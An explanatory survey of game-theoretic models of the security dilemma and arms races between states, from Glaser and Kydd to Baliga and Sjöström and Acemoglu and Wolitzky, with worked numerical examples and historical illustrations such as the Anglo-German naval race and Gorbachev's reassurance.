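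A hypothetical example shows how a weapon can both protect a state and endanger it. Suppose state B will attack state A if its chance of success multiplied by the value it places on A's land is more than 10, the cost of war. B values the land partly for its own sake and partly as protection against A. Its chance of success is now 50 percent. If A arms, the chance falls to 45 percent, but B's fear raises the land's protective value by a third. If A shows restraint, the chance rises to 55 percent, but the protective value falls by half.

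| What B wants the land for | Present | A arms | A shows restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly protection (4 for itself, 15 for protection) | 9.5 | **10.8** | 6.3 |
| Both (10 for itself, 9 for protection) | 9.5 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| Only the land itself (19, and 0 for protection) | 9.5 | 8.6 | **10.5** |

B attacks at the figures in bold. As in Jervis's spiral and deterrence models, arming provokes the frightened rival, and restraint tempts the greedy rival that already feels safe. Glaser thought unilateral concessions to a greedy, secure rival were always misguided. He thought restraint could still be wise against the greedy, insecure rival in the middle row, because reducing its fear might outweigh the loss of military strength. Which effect is larger depends on the case. If B valued the land at 16 for itself and 3 for protection, arming would reduce the figure to 9 and restraint would raise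 it to 9.6.

The middle row concerns another of Schweller's claims, that there is no security dilemma once a greedy state is present. A greedy state can also be afraid, and a defender that ignores its fear may provoke the attack it is trying to deter. Glaser still thought greed mattered, because the more a rival's ambitions come from greed, the less a defender has to lose by frightening it.

The severity of the dilemma depends on the offense-defense balance and on whether offense can be told from defense. Glaser added two more factors, how greedy the rival is and how much it knows about the state's own aims. Suppose two pairs of neighbors have identical armies and borders. In a pair where B is nearly sure that A has no aggressive aims toward it, A can buy a good deal of protection before B becomes alarmed, but where B already suspects A, the same purchase may start an arms race.

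A state can easily overestimate how well others know its motives. Some scholars argued in the 1990s that mature democracies debate policy so openly that others can learn their motives. According to Glaser, a democracy that wrongly believes this of itself makes the mistake Butterfield described, building arms freely and then taking its rival's response as proof of greed.

In Glaser's account, restraint is in a state's own interest because it makes a rival less likely to attack. But a government that is unsure of its rival's aims, as Britain was in the 1930s, has to rely on an estimate of them. In that situation, restraint may also improve the rival's estimate of the state that shows it, though only if a greedy state would be unwilling to show the same restraint. Kydd worked out this condition formally.

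## Kydd's model of rational distrust and reassurance, 1997 to 2006

Jervis, Van Evera and Glaser all thought that one state's arms can make another more suspicious, but none of them had derived this from what two rational states want and believe. Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist, did so in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*. In his game, two security seekers can arm, grow more afraid of each other and go to war even though neither makes a mistake.

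### The moves of the game

At the start of the game, chance, which game theorists call "Nature", makes each state either greedy or a security seeker, and each state learns only its own type. Each then receives a private sign of the other's type, which is right more often than wrong. Kydd suggested thinking of the sign as the product of intelligence gathering, and he stressed that the other side does not send it on purpose. A state becomes fearful if its sign points to greed and trusting otherwise. Greedy states and security seekers can each be fearful or trusting, which makes four types.

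Arlt (2018), in *Arms Races and the Onset of War*, describes the moves that follow. Both states choose at the same time whether to attack. If neither does, each decides whether to build weapons, which cost money but improve its chances in a war. Each then sees whether the other has built, both choose again whether to attack, and the game ends. Attacking first brings an advantage, which Kydd thought the game needed because two security seekers would otherwise be in no danger of fighting each other.

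Suppose that 20 percent of states are greedy and that the private sign is right 75 percent of the time. Out of 100 neighbors, the sign will point to greed for 15 of the 20 greedy ones and for 20 of the 80 security seekers. A state that receives this sign should put the chance that its neighbor is greedy at 43 percent (15 out of 35). A state that receives the opposite sign should put it at 8 percent (5 out of 65). Both have reasoned correctly, and they disagree only because they saw different evidence.

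### Why doubt about the other's beliefs matters

Kydd's states are unsure what the other side wants and what the other side thinks they want. The second uncertainty complicates the game, but the spiral depends on it. If all security seekers were equally afraid, they would all make the same choice. If they all built arms, as greedy states do, building would reveal nothing. If none of them did, building would prove greed, and no security seeker would come under suspicion for it. Building can make a peaceful state look suspicious only if some security seekers build and others don't. In Kydd's game, whether a security seeker builds depends on how much it fears the other state.

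When A sees B build arms, it weighs two explanations. B may be greedy, or B may be a security seeker that thinks A is greedy. A knows its own aims, but it can't tell whether B has received a misleading sign about them.

In the equilibrium that produces a spiral, every greedy state builds, and so does every fearful security seeker. Only trusting security seekers hold back. With the numbers above, the two kinds of security seeker see their neighbor like this:

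| | Fearful security seeker | Trusting security seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the neighbor is greedy | 43% | 8% |
| Chance that it is a frightened security seeker | 14% | 23% |
| Chance that it is a trusting security seeker | 43% | 69% |
| What the state does | Builds | Holds back |
| Chance that the neighbor is greedy, if the neighbor builds | 75% | 25% |

New arms help a state against a greedy neighbor but harm it against a frightened one, which would have stayed peaceful if it had seen no new weapons. The fearful state builds because it believes its neighbor is three times as likely to be greedy as frightened. The trusting state believes the odds are the other way round.

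If two fearful security seekers face each other, both build arms, and each raises its estimate of the chance that the other is greedy from 43 to 75 percent. Each also expects an attack whether the other is greedy or fearful, since a greedy state wants war and a fearful one has just watched its neighbor arm. With the payoffs used earlier for two security seekers, a state should attack if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is below about 29 percent. Here each puts that chance at zero, so both attack, although neither wanted the other's land or misread the evidence.

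Suspicion can also fall in this equilibrium. A state that doesn't build shows that it is a trusting security seeker, because no other type refrains from building. It also has reason to stay peaceful when its neighbor builds, because there is a 75 percent chance that the neighbor is only frightened, and a frightened neighbor will relax when it sees no weapons on the other side.

Arlt points out that the game has only one round of building, so it covers a single step in an arms race. Kydd thought that more rounds would complicate the game without adding much. When his states keep the peace, they do so because of what they believe about each other, rather than from the fear of later retaliation that sustains cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

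### What a build-up should teach a careful observer

A simpler example leaves out the private signs. Suppose again that 20 percent of neighbors are greedy, that greedy neighbors always build, and that security seekers build half the time. Out of 100 neighbors, 20 greedy ones and 40 security seekers will build. An observer who sees its neighbor build should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that the neighbor is greedy from 20 to 33 percent (20 out of 60). If the neighbor does not build, the observer should lower its estimate to zero, because greedy neighbors always build.

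The observer has a 60 percent chance of ending up at 33 percent and a 40 percent chance of ending up at zero, which averages to 20 percent, where it began. In general, when an observer updates correctly, the average of its possible later beliefs equals its starting belief. If a government could foresee that the evidence would on balance make it more suspicious, it should already be more suspicious.

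An observer who updates correctly can still be misled in a particular case, since half of the security seekers in the example build and look more dangerous as a result. But these errors do not accumulate in one direction. The average estimated probability that a security seeker is greedy falls from 20 percent to about 17, while the estimate for a greedy neighbor rises to 33. An observer who makes Butterfield's mistake takes all 60 neighbors that build for greedy, so its average estimate across all neighbors rises from 20 percent to 60. Over many rounds, this bias can make peaceful rivals steadily more suspicious of each other, which correct updating would do only through bad luck.

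However, the averages apply to beliefs, and states' behavior can still get worse. Suppose a state stays unarmed only if it is at least 75 percent sure that its neighbor is peaceful. Before any news it is 80 percent sure, so it stays unarmed. After the news it arms against 60 of every 100 neighbors, and 40 of those 60 are peaceful. Where striking first is an advantage, one unlucky round may be enough to start a war, which no later evidence can correct.

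### When security seekers hold back

Kydd also described an equilibrium in which fearful security seekers do not build either. Only greedy states build, so a state that holds back for one round is certainly a security seeker. According to the article, weak states and states that an arms race or war would hurt badly are especially likely to hold back to signal good intentions.

The fearful state in the table shows why. On the same scale as before, peace is worth 0.5 and a war in which both attack is worth 0.15. If arms would improve the state's result against a greedy attacker by 0.2, building gains 0.2 in 43 percent of cases, for an expected gain of 0.086. It loses 0.35 in the 14 percent of cases where it turns a frightened neighbor's restraint into war, for an expected loss of about 0.05. The state therefore builds unless the weapons cost more than about 0.036.

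If weapons cost 0.05, the state does better to hold back. It should also hold back if it is so weak that arms would improve its result by only 0.1, because the gain then shrinks to 0.043. The same is true if war is more destructive, so that fighting is worth −0.15, because the loss from frightening a peaceful neighbor then grows to 0.093. Restraint also becomes easier to sustain once all security seekers hold back, because a state that builds will then look greedy to every peaceful neighbor, and the chance that its neighbor is peaceful is 57 percent rather than 14 percent.

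Restraint is evidence of peaceful intent only if greedy states don't imitate it. A greedy state might also hold back, let its neighbor relax and then attack. Kydd wrote that a concession with no military importance would be cheap talk, meaning a message the sender loses nothing by sending, and that an aggressive state would not hesitate to make it. If the concession is too large, a security seeker can't risk making it. A persuasive concession therefore has to carry a moderate risk.

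### The Anglo-German naval race

Kydd illustrated the model with the naval competition between Britain and Germany before 1914. In a 1907 interview with the *Daily Telegraph*, the kaiser tried to reassure the British by claiming that the German navy was being built against the Japanese and that he had given the British their winning strategy in the Boer War. Kydd called the claims preposterous and noted that they only worsened relations. A Germany that meant to challenge Britain would have said the same about Japan, so even a more plausible version should not have reassured a careful British government.

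The ships were harder to dismiss. A greedy Germany would have built them, but so would a Germany that feared Britain. German leaders did fear that the Royal Navy might destroy their ships in harbor before the fleet was strong enough to defend itself. Historians call this fear the "Copenhagen complex," after the British seizure of the Danish fleet in 1807. During the naval scare of 1909, ministers in Britain's governing Liberal Party fought over how much to spend on the navy, as one would expect if some were trusting and others fearful before the German build-up began.

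Kydd noted that many historians think the continental powers had aggressive aims, so one side in this race may have been greedy. His result about weak states gives a further reason to suspect Germany. Germany was weaker at sea, but as Grey had pointed out, Britain's fleet could not conquer it. If Germany had wanted only safety, it would have risked less by holding back than Britain would have, though its colonies and trade would have stayed exposed. Germany kept building, which doesn't prove greed but should have made Britain suspect it more than if a country that depended on its fleet had done the same.

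### The trust threshold

In his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd turned from arms to cooperation in general. Wheeler (2008) quotes his definition of trust as the belief that the other side would rather cooperate than exploit one's own cooperation. A security seeker cooperates only if its trust reaches a threshold. If a trustworthy rival will cooperate and an untrustworthy one will defect, the threshold is Jervis's fraction, (DD − CD) / [(DD − CD) + (CC − DC)], which is 50 percent with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

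Jervis's fraction applied to the chance that the other side will cooperate. That chance depends on more than trust, because a trustworthy state may defect out of fear. Suppose A is 80 percent sure that B is a security seeker, but thinks a security-seeking B is only 60 percent likely to trust A enough to cooperate. A should then put the chance of cooperation at 48 percent and, if its threshold is 50 percent, defect.

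Wheeler thinks the philosopher Martin Hollis gave a powerful critique of this way of explaining trust. Hollis argued that trust requires people to give up profitable chances to exploit others, which those who care only about their own gains can never do. The criticism is strong if trust means relying on somebody to resist temptation. Kydd's security seekers face no such temptation, because they prefer mutual cooperation to any other outcome. His account is narrower than the ordinary meaning of trust, but it covers the security dilemma between peaceful states.

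### How often distrust is right

Kydd argued in the book that two rational security seekers can fall into a spiral, but that most spirals will include a greedy state. With the numbers used for the 1997 game, 32 of 100 random pairs of states end up in a mutual build-up. In 28 of these, a greedy state has met either another greedy state or a security seeker that correctly fears it. The other 4 are pairs of security seekers that fear each other, out of 64 pairs in which both states are security seekers. Greedy states are more likely to be feared because the evidence states have about each other is right more often than wrong.

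The result depends on how much suspicion a state needs before it arms. If the threshold is 50 percent, a state arms only when it thinks its neighbor is probably untrustworthy, and if its beliefs are sound it will usually be right. A state that must be 87.5 percent confident that its neighbor is trustworthy will arm against one it considers 80 percent likely to be trustworthy, and in such cases will be wrong four times out of five. Distrust is therefore more often correct among states that can survive a mistake. Later models take the case of states that cannot survive one to its extreme, with very small doubts setting off a race.

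Kydd applied the argument to the origins of the Cold War. He defended an older account, in which a security-minded and at first trusting United States faced a suspicious and probably expansionist Soviet Union, against the view that two security seekers had come into conflict unintentionally. Jervis's archival evidence about Stalin also supports the older account. That account fits Kydd's own model less well, because stronger states in the model are more likely to be expansionist, and the United States was much stronger than the Soviet Union in 1945.

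### How much a state must risk to reassure

Most of the games in the book end before the players can act on what they learn from each other's conduct. The exception is a game of reassurance, in which an actor reveals peaceful aims through conduct that a greedy actor would lose too much by imitating. Kydd (2000) had already published the game's central result, that reassurance works if trustworthy actors are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

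Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give a version with payoffs that can be used to calculate how large the risk should be. Two states play twice, and the first round is worth *s* times as much as the second. A security seeker gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting the other, 0 if both defect and −1 if the other exploits it. A greedy state gets 2 from exploiting the other and 1 from mutual cooperation. Each state believes the other is a security seeker with probability *t*.

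Suppose that security seekers cooperate in the first round, and cooperate in the second with anyone who did the same. A greedy state can defect at once, which gives it 2*s* if the other is a security seeker and nothing otherwise, for an expected 2*st*. Or it can imitate a security seeker. If the other is a security seeker, it then gets *s* in the first round and 2 from betraying the other in the second. If the other is greedy, it loses *s*. Imitation is therefore worth *t*(*s* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*s*. Defecting at once is at least as good when *s* is at least 2*t*, so the first round has to be important enough for a greedy state to defect in it.

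A security seeker that cooperates expects a payoff of *t*(2*s* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*s*, and one that defects expects *ts*. If *t* is below one half, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when *s* is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

| Initial trust | First-round stakes that separate the types |
|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 to 2 |
| 20% | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 to 0.11 |

The range exists at every level of trust. Greedy states and security seekers lose equally when exploited, but only a greedy state also gives up a gain by cooperating, so a security seeker will always accept slightly higher stakes. Kydd concluded that genuine security seekers can come to cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range becomes very narrow as trust falls, and choosing stakes within it requires the states to know each other's payoffs and level of trust quite precisely.

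Kydd's main example of successful reassurance was Mikhail Gorbachev. Under him, the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan and eastern Europe, often without asking for anything in return. An expansionist government would have refused to do this, and even very suspicious American observers eventually changed their minds. A competing explanation holds that American leaders responded chiefly to Gorbachev's liberalization of Soviet politics. The effects of the withdrawals and the reforms are hard to separate because the two came so close together.

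Kydd's argument is about rational states. In his later textbook, *International Relations Theory*, he calls the assumption that states are rational "clearly false, as a descriptive matter", though perhaps close enough in some settings. Yoder and Haynes tested the reassurance game on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played it repeatedly for small sums with randomly assigned types. As Kydd had predicted, security seekers were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate. They made fewer than 60 percent of all cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest.

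But the subjects cooperated far less than rational players would have. Even when trust was high, pairs of security seekers cooperated in the second round at most 54 percent of the time at stakes where the theory predicts they always will. When trust was low, they failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time at intermediate stakes. Some of this caution was a mistake. In one condition, given how the other subjects played, cooperating in the first round was worth $0.91 on average and defecting $0.65. The security seekers who defected when they should have cooperated were also worse at guessing the other player's type. They were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated. Students playing for a dollar may not behave like foreign ministers, but the result suggests that much real distrust comes from pessimism that the evidence doesn't support.

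### Montgomery's objection

Montgomery argued in 2006 that reassurance is often too dangerous even for states that judge the evidence well. To reassure a rival, a security seeker has to do something a greedy state would refuse to do, which usually means giving up forces that could win a war. But it may need those forces to survive if the rival turns out to be greedy. Yoder and Haynes call this a "Goldilocks problem", because the steps a state could take tend to be either too small to persuade anyone or too risky.

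In Kydd's model, a step of the right size always exists because the stakes can take any value, but a government has to choose among the measures it actually has, such as canceling a class of warships or withdrawing an army. At 10 percent trust, the first step would have to be worth between 20 and 25 percent of the main issue, and the government may have nothing of that size to offer. Splitting a large concession into parts helps only if each part would still require a greedy state to give up something it wants. Montgomery concludes that reassurance is safe only where offense and defense differ and neither has the advantage. This is probably too strict, since a state can also signal through trade, treaties or domestic reform, which he left aside to concentrate on military posture.

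Kydd illustrated the argument with the Anglo-German naval race, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms reductions. In the naval race, a British fleet small enough to reassure Germany might have been too small to protect the shipping on which Britain depended. Khrushchev could cut his army while relying on nuclear weapons, so an expansionist Soviet government might have made the same cuts to save money. Gorbachev gave up forces that an invasion of western Europe would have needed, so an expansionist government would have been much less likely to make the same concessions. He could make them partly because nuclear weapons still protected the Soviet Union as its army withdrew.

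## How a small doubt can make an arms race certain, 2004 to 2023

In Kydd's model, security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. This conclusion depends on dividing states into two types, greedy and peaceful. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) let reluctance to arm vary, so that some peaceful states need very little provocation to arm and others need a great deal. Nearly every state in their model likes it best when neither side arms. Yet under certain conditions, the only equilibrium is an arms race with probability one.

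### How fear spreads from the few to the many

Two states decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each has a cost of arming, *c*, that only it knows. The cost includes the money spent, the other uses of that money the leader gives up, and any moral reluctance, so a rival can't work it out from a budget. If only one state arms, it gains an advantage worth *µ* and the other loses *d*. Suppose *µ* is 0.5, *d* is 10, and each state's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 9.

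| | Rival arms | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **State arms** | −*c* | 0.5 − *c* |
| **State holds back** | −10 | 0 |

If a state thinks its rival will arm with probability *p*, arming is worth 0.5(1 − *p*) − *c* and holding back is worth −10*p*. It should therefore arm if *c*, its cost of arming, is below 0.5 + 9.5*p*.

A state with a cost below 0.5 arms whatever it expects its rival to do. These greedy states make up 5.6 percent of the total, and the rest have Stag Hunt preferences. A state in the middle of the range, with a cost of 4.5, would arm only if it thought the chance of facing an armed rival was at least 42 percent, so a 5.6 percent chance of meeting a greedy state gives it no direct reason to arm.

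A state with a cost of 0.8 also prefers peace, but its cost is low enough that a 5.6 percent risk of facing an armed rival makes it arm. The same is true of every state with a cost below 1.03, which is 0.5 + 9.5 × 0.056. Once these states arm too, the risk rises to 11.4 percent, which is enough to make states with costs up to 1.58 arm. Every state can work this out about every other, and the reasoning continues until all of them arm.

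| Step in the reasoning | States arm if their cost is below | Chance that a rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 1.03 | 11.4% |
| 3 | 1.58 | 17.6% |
| 4 | 2.17 | 24.1% |
| 7 | 4.14 | 46.0% |
| 10 | 6.45 | 71.7% |
| 12 | 8.22 | 91.3% |
| 13 | 9 (everyone) | 100% |

These steps happen only in the states' reasoning, and no state has seen a weapon or received any news about its rival. The most reluctant state arms, accepting a loss of 9 to avoid losing 10. If only the greedy states had armed, it would have lost just 0.56 or so on average by holding back.

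Extra layers of suspicion made no difference in Schelling's game because his players all valued the outcomes identically, so no player was slightly more nervous than the others and therefore the next to give in to fear.

Every state still arms even if greedy states are rarer. If arming alone brings a gain of only 0.01, just one state in 900 always arms, and the reasoning takes 45 steps instead of 13 to reach the same result. If the gain were zero, no state would always arm, and mutual restraint would be an equilibrium.

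The result requires governments to reason this far. A government that stopped at step 3 would estimate a 17.6 percent chance of facing an armed rival and would arm only if its own cost were below 2.17. About three quarters of such governments would not arm, so in this model two governments that reason less thoroughly have a better chance of peace.

### When the chain breaks

Let *F*(*c*) be the share of states with costs no higher than *c*. Baliga and Sjöström proved that a race is certain, however small the gain from arming alone, if

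*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*.

They call this the multiplier condition. A state with cost *c* that expects every lower-cost state to arm will lose *F*(*c*) × *d* on average if it does not arm. If this loss is at least *c*, the state arms too, and the same reasoning then applies to states with slightly higher costs. In the example, *F*(*c*) is *c*/9, so the expected loss is 1.11*c*, which is above *c* at every cost.

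The condition fails if few states have low costs. Suppose *F*(*c*) is (*c*/9)², which makes high costs much more common than low ones. With the original gain of 0.5, only 0.31 percent of states always arm. Fear of them leads states with costs up to 0.529 to arm too, but this adds so few states that the cutoff barely moves again. It settles near 0.533, where 0.35 percent of states arm and two random states both hold back more than 99 percent of the time. Everyone arming is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one.

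An arms race was certain in the spread with one greedy state in 900, even though it had fewer greedy states than this one. The number of greedy states therefore matters less than the number of peaceful states that are nearly ready to arm.

Governments can also avoid the race if they know roughly how reluctant their rivals are to arm. If 99 percent of states have arming costs between 4 and 5, a state in that group has at most a 1 percent chance of facing one with a cost below 4. Even if all such rivals armed, it would lose only 0.1 on average by holding back, so it holds back. For an arms race to be certain, the chance that the other side is greedy can be tiny, but there must be a lot of uncertainty about how reluctant the other side is to arm.

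Openness by one side can be enough to prevent an arms race. Suppose everyone knows that B's cost is 4. B will hold back if it fears only the 5.6 percent of states that always arm. A can foresee this, so A has no reason to arm unless it is greedy. In the earlier example, a perfect reputation did not protect a state, but that state thought its rival was 60 percent likely to be greedy.

The chain also stops if some states would rather be defenseless than arm. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström worked out where it stops. If the cost of arming ranges from 0 to 12, one state in six never arms, because arming would cost it more than the 10 it would lose by being defenseless. Only states with costs below 2.4 then arm, which is 20 percent of them. If costs range only up to 10.5, one state in 21 never arms, and half of all states arm.

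All of this assumes that the states meet only once. Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, repeated the game and found that the fear of setting off a race can offset the fear of being left behind. A state with a cost of 0.3 gains 0.2 by arming alone in a single game. If the cost recurs every year and its rival arms in reply, the state gains 0.2 in the first year and loses 0.3 in every later one. If each state values next year's result at 90 percent of this year's, there is an equilibrium in which only the 0.6 percent of states with costs below about 0.06 arm.

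Balsgaard suggested that this explains why so few countries have acquired nuclear weapons. He also found that states which never arm make peace harder to sustain when the game is repeated, because an aggressive state goes unpunished when it meets one. When the game is played only once, these states help peace by stopping fear from spreading.

### How talk can prevent the race

Kydd's objection to cheap talk applies here too. Every state wants its rival unarmed whatever it plans to do itself, so a greedy state would say whatever a peaceful one says. Baliga and Sjöström showed that the obvious scheme, in which states with low costs send a threatening message and all the others send a friendly one, always ends in an arms race. They then found a less obvious scheme that works because, while all states want the other side to hold back, some also badly want to know what it will do.

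Each state says either "Hawk" or "Dove" before it decides whether to arm. With the original numbers, the equilibrium divides states into three groups:

- The 26 percent with costs below 2.33 say Dove and arm anyway.
- The 13 percent with costs between 2.33 and 3.51 say Hawk.
- The 61 percent with costs above 3.51 say Dove and mean it.

If both say Hawk, both hold back, because each has shown that it isn't greedy. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both arm. If both say Dove, the sincere states hold back and the insincere ones arm.

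The table gives the expected result for one state from each group. Without talk, the three would get −1, −3 and −9.

| Cost of arming | Say Hawk | Say Dove, then arm | Say Dove, then arm only if the other says Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | **−0.69** | −2.72 |
| 3 | **−2.61** | −2.69 | −2.98 |
| 9 | −7.82 | −8.69 | **−3.77** |

The state with an arming cost of 1 wants only to catch its rival unarmed, and saying Dove gives it the best chance. The state with a cost of 9 will do almost anything to avoid arming. The state in between doesn't mind arming much, but it strongly wants to avoid arming when its rival doesn't, or staying unarmed when its rival arms. Saying Hawk guarantees that its choice will match its rival's.

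The Dove message is still unreliable, since greedy states send it too. It becomes good enough because the states in the middle don't send it, and fear would have spread through them from the few greedy states to the many peaceful ones.

Baliga and Sjöström proved that the probability of an arms race is arbitrarily close to zero if greedy states are rare enough. Solving the model's equations for three values of the gain shows that they have to be very rare.

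| Gain from arming alone | States that always arm | Chance that neither side arms, without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 0% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 0.11% | 0% | 82% |
| 0.0001 | 0.001% | 0% | 98% |

With the original numbers, both sides arm 29 percent of the time, and only one side arms 32 percent of the time. Talk also works only if both sides expect it to, because there is always another equilibrium in which they ignore the messages.

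The paper matches each kind of message with a historical case. Churchill seems to have been a sincere Dove when he proposed a pause in battleship building for 1913, and Germany's refusal led to the mutual build-up that the model predicts. Hitler signed a naval accord in 1935 that limited his fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, without intending to keep to it. Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the labels depend on knowing how each case ended.

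### How an extremist can spread the fear

A third party can use a public statement or gesture to do the opposite. Baliga and Sjöström added an extremist from country A who wants A to be aggressive. The extremist knows how willing A's leader is to act, and everyone knows what the extremist wants. He can influence events only through public statements or gestures. Their example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped to set off the Second Intifada.

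In the version of the game where costs run up to 12, each side is aggressive 20 percent of the time without the extremist. In equilibrium, the extremist provokes only if A's cost is between 5.43 and 8.42. If A's cost is lower, A will be aggressive without provocation, and if it is higher, A won't be aggressive even when provoked. After a provocation, B knows that A will be aggressive, so B is aggressive unless its cost is above 10. Aggression is then A's best reply to what B will probably do. Both leaders understand the extremist's strategy, but neither would gain by being the only one to ignore him.

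The extremist's silence does harm as well, because B takes it as a sign that A may be so aggressive that it needs no provoking. B then acts aggressively if its cost of doing so is below 6.22, compared with 2.4 without an extremist. Overall, his presence raises the chance of aggression from 20 percent to about 70 percent for A and 60 percent for B.

### When the doubt concerns a shared situation

In all these models, each state's cost is private and independent of its rival's. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) considers doubt about something both sides share, the offense-defense balance. The two states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if attack has the advantage and in a Stag Hunt if defense does. Neither doubts the other's character, but their estimates of the balance differ slightly.

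Suppose a single number measures the balance, and the two states face a Stag Hunt when it is above zero and a Prisoner's Dilemma otherwise. One state sees the number exactly and the other sees it with an error of up to 1. Each then thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere within 1 of its own. Suppose the Stag Hunt payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and −5, so a state will cooperate only if it is at least 87.5 percent confident that the other will.

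A state with an estimate below −1 is sure that it is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so it defects. A state with an estimate of −0.25 thinks the other's estimate lies between −1.25 and 0.75. One eighth of that range is below −1, so this state can be at most 87.5 percent confident that the other will cooperate, which is just enough for it to cooperate. Any state with a lower estimate is less confident and defects. The same argument then applies to states with estimates below 0.5, then 1.25, and so on without end, with the cutoff rising by 0.75 each time. After 135 steps, it covers even two states with estimates of 100, so they defect too.

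At 100, each state is certain that it is in a Stag Hunt, certain that the other is certain, and so on for about a hundred layers. Cooperation still fails because of higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what another state believes, including what it believes about one's own beliefs. The certainty eventually runs out, and the fear that begins there spreads back through the layers.

The argument depends on how confident states must be to cooperate. In this example, if they must be more than 50 percent confident, fear spreads to states with higher and higher estimates. If they need to be only one-third confident, as in several of the cases Jervis considered, the limit moves down at each step, and states with high estimates can cooperate.

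It is hard to believe that governments literally reason through 135 steps. Acharya and Ramsay described the higher-order doubt as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how others see them. They concluded that their results support the logic of Mearsheimer's pessimism but do not show how often it applies. They argued that the model fits the First World War, when governments misjudged the military balance, but not the Second, when the problem was what Germany wanted.

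### Why talk often fails here

Acharya and Ramsay found no exchange of messages that led to cooperation in the cases they could solve, provided that each state always prefers the other to cooperate. Both states still defect when only one can send messages and it has a limited list to choose from. They also defect when each has two possible messages, if a state loses less than a seventh as much by defecting on a cooperative partner as by being betrayed. Acharya and Ramsay could not rule out that a richer exchange would work.

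In their simplest proof, a state with the lowest estimate at which any state would ever cooperate does so after hearing a certain message. A rival with a slightly lower estimate plans to defect but still wants the other side to cooperate, so it sends that message too. The message therefore doesn't remove the danger it was meant to remove.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, states with intermediate costs of arming gain by sending a message that distinguishes them from other states, even though this makes their rivals more likely to arm. When the doubt is about a shared fact, states with similar estimates have nearly the same preferences, so none gains enough by distinguishing itself. Diplomacy should therefore help two governments unsure of each other's reluctance to arm more than two unsure of what a new weapon can do. For the second pair, public evidence may work better than private assurances.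 Baliga and Sjöström cite research on related models in which a sufficiently precise public signal makes peace possible again, because each side then knows what the other knows.

### More weapons and less deterrence

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, studied how such doubts affect deterrence. They distinguished predatory attacks, which a state makes to gain from a peaceful neighbor, from preemptive ones, which it makes for fear of being attacked. In their model, more weapons always make peace easier to sustain if both sides have complete information, but can also make it harder if the two sides see their situation slightly differently.

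Hypothetical payoffs show why. Peace is worth 4 in every row.

| Arsenals | Attack a peaceful neighbor | Both attack | Be attacked while holding back | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Medium | 2 | 0 | −5 | 71% |
| Large | −20 | −22 | −25 | 11% |

A state that attacks a peaceful neighbor loses 1 with small arsenals, 2 with medium ones and 24 with large ones, so larger arsenals deter predatory attacks more strongly. But medium arsenals also make it much worse to be struck first, and the fear that leads states to preempt grows faster than deterrence. With large arsenals, war is so terrible for everyone that striking first hardly helps.

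Chassang and Padró i Miquel also found that unequal strength can make peace easier when the two sides see their situation differently. Balsgaard explains that when forces are unequal, neither side can gain a decisive advantage by striking first, whereas two equal forces each have reason to fear a first strike. The prospect of outside peacekeepers can also help, presumably because a state that expects rescue loses less by waiting.

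### Misreading and the length of conflicts

Each of these models covers either one decision or a sequence in which states see each other's actions clearly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky added errors of observation and distinguished three kinds of imperfect information. Mistrust is a state's doubt about the other side's preferences or capabilities. Misperception is a mistaken view of what the other side did. Misunderstanding is a state's doubt about what the other side has seen, or how far the other side trusts it.

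In the repeated game, two states take turns moving first, and the other responds to the move it thinks it saw. Suppose each state is 20 percent likely to be "bad", meaning always hostile, and a peaceful move looks hostile 5 percent of the time. With the Stag Hunt payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a normal state moving first will try peace if it thinks the other is less than 65 percent likely to be bad.

If both states are normal but B mistakes A's first move for a hostile one, B's estimate that A is bad rises from 20 to 83 percent. Out of 100 states like A, 20 are bad and look hostile, and 4 of the 80 normal ones look hostile by mistake, so 20 of the 24 that look hostile are bad. B then starts the next round with a hostile move.

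The outcome depends on whether A knows about the mistake. If it does, A understands why B is hostile and keeps making peaceful moves until B reads one correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky proved that two normal states will then eventually settle into peace. If A doesn't know, it allows for a mistake by either side but still raises its estimate of the probability that B is bad to 72 percent. A then turns hostile. B expected this from a normal state as well as a bad one, so it learns nothing from the change. The two stay in conflict permanently because of one error that neither can identify.

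### Why long conflict can stop being informative

The outcome changes if each generation knows how the other side last behaved but not how the trouble began, a case Acemoglu and Wolitzky also considered. In the first round, hostility is strong evidence that the other group is bad. By the end of the third, a mistake in any of the three rounds could have started the conflict, and about 11.4 of 80 normal groups would be in one. The probability that a hostile group is bad falls to 64 percent (20 out of 31.4), below the 65 percent limit. The next generation therefore tries peace even though it has seen only hostility. Another mistake will later start the cycle again.

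If the limit were lower and the fighting lasted longer, the estimate would keep falling toward the original 20 percent. By then, nearly every pair of groups would have stumbled into conflict, so a group could learn almost nothing about the other side from the fact that they were fighting.

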